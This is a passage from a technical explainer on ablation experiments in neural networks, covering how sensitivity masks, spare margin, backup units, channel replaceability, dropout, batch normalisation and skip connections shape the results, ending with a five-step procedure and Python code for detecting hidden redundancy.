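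Results from a thresholded mask can mislead in the same way. Suppose the network predicts A as long as it has either of two units, whose sensitivity scores are 0.30 and 0.12, and only scores above 0.20 are in the top 10%. A mask with q = 0.9 and α = 0 removes only the first unit, so the prediction stays at A. If 0.12 is in the top half of scores, lowering q to 0.5 removes both units, and the prediction changes to B. Little or no drop in accuracy at q = 0.9 is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't need what the masked positions compute. A large drop at q = 0.5 doesn't prove redundancy either, because that mask removes five times as many positions.

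Rescaling or shifting an activation doesn't change its sensitivity score, so two perfectly correlated activations have equal scores, and a thresholded mask selects both or neither. The substitutes that remain after masking are therefore imperfect copies, such as a unit that responds to the same objects but reacts less to blur.

### Spare margin and real backups

The two units in the example don't have to be copies. One could respond to stripes and the other to pointed ears, and the table would look the same. Top-1 accuracy can't distinguish this from a network in which one unit replaces the other, but the margin (A's score minus B's) can. Here a second network passes on only the larger of the two activations, as max pooling does:

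| Score of A | Margin, unedited | Margin, one removed | Margin, both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of both units | 3.5 | 0.5 | −2.5 |
| Larger of the two | 0.5 | 0.5 | −2.5 |

When the network adds the units' activations, removing either unit lowers the margin by 3 and removing both lowers it by 6. The effects are additive, and the prediction survives a single removal only because the original margin was larger than 3. When the network takes the larger activation, removing either unit alone leaves the margin unchanged and removing both lowers it by 3, so each unit is a backup for the other.

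Spare margin seems to explain many harmless removals in vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) describes attention heads that favour an answer from general knowledge over what the picture shows. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing 21 such heads together changed some answers, but 85.5% of those answers stayed the same no matter which single head was removed. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was only 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect. Removing a single head still lowered the margin by 0.2 to 1.7 points, so the heads contributed even when the answer didn't change.

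*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) gives evidence of real backups in GPT-2 small, a language model that had to complete a sentence with the right name. The margin started at 2.57, and removing the three main attention heads lowered it by only 0.28. Removing these heads and their backups together, eleven heads in all, lowered it by 1.30, while the drops from removing each of the eleven alone add up to 0.67. For a random set of eleven heads, the joint effect was roughly the sum of the individual effects. Spare margin can't explain this result, because the experiment measured the margin itself.

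A unit that seems to switch on as a backup may instead have been active all along. Suppose a unit adds 3 to A's score and a later unit subtracts a third of whatever the first one adds. Removing the first unit lowers the score by 2 instead of 3, as if something had compensated for the loss. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) found this pattern in four language models, where 52 of the 81 components they tested opposed the signal under study in proportion to its strength. The output of a backup that switches on only after a loss would not change until the signal fell below some level, so running a mask at several values of α between 0 and 1 could help distinguish the two cases.

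### Relevance to the task and replaceability

Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026), in *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*, separated how much a channel is related to the task from how well other channels in its layer can replace it. They trained ResNet-18, VGG-16 and MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, five times each from different random starts. Their main measures for channel *i* are

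input capture = ½ log(1 + sᵢ / σ₀²)

peer overlap = average of −½ log(1 − ρᵢⱼ²) over all other channels j in the layer

task relevance = −½ log(1 − ρᵢ²)

Here sᵢ is the variance of the weighted sum that channel *i*'s filter computes from its input, and σ₀² is the median of these variances in the layer. The correlation between channels *i* and *j* is ρᵢⱼ, and ρᵢ is the correlation between channel *i*'s average activation and the margin of the correct class over the highest-scoring other class. A channel that captures a lot of the input's variation and overlaps little with other channels should be hard to replace.

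Within a layer, the rank correlation between input capture and task relevance was 0.012 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.08 across layers and training runs. A channel's input capture therefore barely predicts its task relevance. Training weakens the relationship. The correlation was about 0.7 in both networks before training, and after ten passes through the training data it had fallen to 0.39 in ResNet-18 and 0.05 in VGG-16.

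The 0.012 figure doesn't involve peer overlap, so by itself it doesn't show that relevant channels are replaceable. Average overlap is also a crude measure. In a layer of 64 channels, a channel with a correlation of 0.99 with one peer and 0 with the rest has an overlap of 0.031. A channel with a correlation of 0.25 with all 63 peers has almost the same overlap, 0.032, but only the first is sure to have a near-copy.

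Safaai and colleagues therefore tested replacement directly. They sampled 2,720 channels at three depths in the 15 networks, removed them one at a time without retraining, and recorded how much the loss rose. Then, instead of leaving the channel out, they filled it with a weighted sum of its top eight peers in the same layer. They fitted the weights on training images and measured the effect on separate ones:

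recovery = (rise after removal − rise after replacement) / rise after removal

If removal raises the loss by 0.010 and replacement raises it by 0.003, the recovery is 70%.

When removing a channel raised the loss by more than 0.001, the replacement reduced the damage in 84.3% of cases, and the median recovery was 68.7%. Recovery correlated more strongly with how well the peers could reconstruct the channel (rank correlation 0.42) than with task relevance (0.23). Among channels of similar task relevance, reconstruction quality still predicted recovery (correlation 0.22), but input capture didn't predict it at all.

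These results show that the peers contain much of the lost information, but not that the network uses it when a channel is missing, because the experimenters computed the weighted sum and inserted it themselves. When a channel is simply removed, the damage is what remains after any compensation by the network itself, and peer overlap predicts that damage only weakly. When Safaai and colleagues compared pairs of channels with similar input capture, removing the one with more overlap did less damage in 55.3% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

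The number of peers needed to reconstruct a channel also changes with depth. In early layers, 28% to 48% of the channels could be reconstructed from a single peer nearly as well as from all the peers together. In the deepest convolutional layers, 67% to 78% of the channels needed at least ten peers. Removing channels in pairs may therefore reveal redundancy near the input but miss it near the output, where the experimenter has to remove larger groups.

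### Removing whole groups of blocks

Kousar and Zia found that size-matched controls did about as much damage as removing single blocks from MambaVision-T. They then removed all six attention mixers at once, which lowered accuracy by 20.6 percentage points, from 82.2% to 61.6%. The drops from removing each mixer alone add up to only 3.0 points.

Some of this compounding could come from changing many blocks at once, whatever they compute. Two changes of size 1 add up to a change of size 2 if they point in the same direction, but only to 1.4 if they are at right angles. Shuffling the channels of every block in a different order destroys any such alignment and makes the control too mild. Kousar and Zia therefore added an aligned control, which uses the same order for all the blocks in a stage. Drops are in percentage points:

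| Edit | Sum of single drops | Joint drop | Joint / sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention mixers, removed | 2.96 | 20.58 | 6.96 |
| Attention mixers, aligned control | 3.09 | 7.81 | 2.52 |
| Attention mixers, unaligned control | 3.09 | 4.22 | 1.36 |
| Mamba mixers, removed | 1.06 | 3.90 | 3.67 |
| Mamba mixers, aligned control | 1.11 | 1.80 | 1.62 |

The drops compound in the aligned control too, so a ratio above 1 does not by itself show that the blocks are backups for each other. But removing the attention mixers together still lowers accuracy by 12.8 points more than the control does. The network therefore depends on something these blocks compute, though this was barely detectable when they were removed one at a time. The larger versions, MambaVision-S and MambaVision-B, showed the same pattern. We can't tell from the accuracies whether the blocks are backups for each other or make separate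 contributions whose loss together uses up the margin.

Pairs of blocks compounded much less. Of the 66 possible pairs, nine lowered accuracy significantly more when removed together than when removed separately, and all nine consisted of blocks of the same type. For the four strongest pairs, the joint drop was 1.44 to 2.26 times the sum of the separate drops, compared with 1.33 to 1.69 times for the aligned controls. Only L2B4 and L2B5 compounded significantly more than their control. Removing them separately lowered accuracy by 1.7 points in total, while removing them together lowered it by about 3.9 points, and 0.84 points of the excess depended on what they computed.

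In a very small network, removing two units together can show that they are used when removing either one alone does not. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* describes a digit classifier with 20 units in its first hidden layer. With two of them removed, the network misclassified more than half of the sixes, though it had classified those same sixes correctly with either one removed alone.

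### Cumulative ablation, dropout and batch normalisation

In a cumulative ablation, the experimenter removes more and more units and plots accuracy against the share removed. Redundancy affects the shape of this curve. Suppose a network stores each feature in *k* identical units and needs only one of them. If the experimenter removes a random fraction *f* of the units, a feature disappears with a probability of about fᵏ. The table shows the share of features that survive:

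| Units removed | 1 copy | 2 copies | 4 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 99% | 99.99% |
| 30% | 70% | 91% | 99.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 10% | 19% | 34.4% |

With four copies, the network loses almost nothing at first and then deteriorates quickly.

A sensitivity mask removes the units with the highest scores. Copies of the same feature have equal scores, so removing the top 10% of units removes every copy of about 10% of the features, no matter how many copies each one has. A shuffled mask of the same size would leave at least one copy of almost every feature. The sensitivity mask could therefore do more damage than the shuffled one even if its units were no more useful than any others. To check this, an experimenter could group strongly correlated channels and shuffle whole groups, so that the control also removes copies together.

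Morcos and colleagues used cumulative ablation to study dropout, a training method that sets a random share of the units to zero at each step. They reasoned that a network could withstand the loss of units by copying information into several of them, but would make only as many copies as the dropout rate required. To test this, they trained fully connected networks on handwritten digits with dropout rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. Some networks were trained on the correct labels and others on random labels, which they could only memorise.

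All the networks lost little training accuracy until the share of removed units reached the dropout rate. Beyond that, accuracy fell much faster in the networks trained on random labels, as expected from the copying argument. The networks trained on correct labels were about equally robust whatever their dropout rate, so the rate used in training doesn't show how well an ordinary classifier tolerates losing units. Dropout also does little to explain the mask results, because AlexNet and VGG11 use it only in their fully connected layers, which Kharyuk and colleagues didn't mask.

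Batch normalisation had a clearer effect. Convolutional networks trained with it on CIFAR-10 kept substantially more accuracy as channels were removed than networks trained without it. Morcos and colleagues repeated the test with four copies of each network and ten random orders of removal. They found that channels in the batch-normalised networks were less class-selective but carried more information about class overall, which suggests that information was spread over more channels.

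A flat accuracy curve can have causes other than unused units. In VGG-19, *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* compared removing 10% and 25% of a layer's filters, in groups with similar weights. Removing 25% did much more damage than removing 10% in some layers, but made almost no further difference in one layer. The proposed explanation is that other filters or layers contain the same features, but that layer may simply contribute little. Removing a much larger share of its filters would help to distinguish between these explanations.

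### Skip connections and ResNet18

Skip connections may be one reason ResNet18 resists distortions. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) points out that a signal can go either through a block's layers or around them, so a network with *n* blocks has 2ⁿ paths from input to output. ResNet18 has eight blocks and therefore 256 paths, and removing the layers of one block leaves 128. A plain network such as VGG11 has only one path through its layers.

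Veit and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. Removing any single layer from a 15-layer VGG network reduced its accuracy to chance. In a 110-layer residual network, removing a single block made no noticeable difference to accuracy, except for a modest drop at the blocks that shrink the grid. The error rate was only about 20% with ten of the 54 blocks removed, and it rose smoothly as they removed more.

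This is hard to apply to the masks because ResNet18 has far fewer blocks, and its convolutional checkpoints all lie where the paths come together, so no signal can go around a mask. Kharyuk and colleagues suggest only that skip connections help sensitivity patterns continue into later layers. Their evidence is ResNet18's small losses in accuracy on altered images, which show the effect of changing the image rather than the effect of masks.

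Batch normalisation, rather than skip connections, might explain why masking reduced ResNet18's accuracy less, because ResNet18 has it and the versions of AlexNet and VGG11 in the study don't. PyTorch also provides a VGG11 with batch normalisation, which could be tested with masks made from its own scores. If it lost as little accuracy as ResNet18 did, skip connections would not be needed to explain the result. To test skip connections directly, an experimenter could mask a block's output just before the addition and compare the drop in accuracy with the drop caused by an equally large change just after it.

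### A procedure for finding hidden dependence

An experimenter can test a sensitivity mask for redundancy in five steps:

1. **Sweep q.** Set α to 0, mask one checkpoint at a time, and lower q from 0.99 to 0.5 in small steps.

2. **Compare bands of scores.** The mask with q = 0.5 removes five bands, each containing a tenth of the positions. Remove each band alone, add up the drops, and compare the sum with the drop from removing all five. In the code below, `drop` runs the validation images with a mask and returns the fall in accuracy:

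```python
def remove(low, high):
    lo, hi = score.quantile(low), score.quantile(high)
    return torch.where((score > lo) & (score <= hi), 0.0, 1.0)

edges = [0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0]
single = sum(drop(remove(a, b)) for a, b in zip(edges, edges[1:]))
joint = drop(remove(0.5, 1.0))
excess = joint - single
```

3. **Remove groups of similar channels.** Bands can separate units that stand in for each other, so also group channels by the correlation between their activations. Remove each group, then each of its members alone. Testing every pair instead would take 2,016 runs for the 64 channels at ResNet18's first checkpoint and 32,640 for the 256 channels at its fourth.

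4. **Measure the margin as well as accuracy.** If the joint drop exceeds the sum in accuracy but not in margin, the images probably had margin to spare. If it exceeds the sum in both, the units may be backups for each other.

5. **Run the same comparison on size-matched controls.** Keep the groups intact when shuffling, and compare the excess, joint minus summed, with that of the controls. The ratio of the two drops is unreliable when single removals cost almost nothing: in the example with two identical units, it would mean dividing by zero. If the joint edit brings accuracy close to chance, repeat the test with a milder α.
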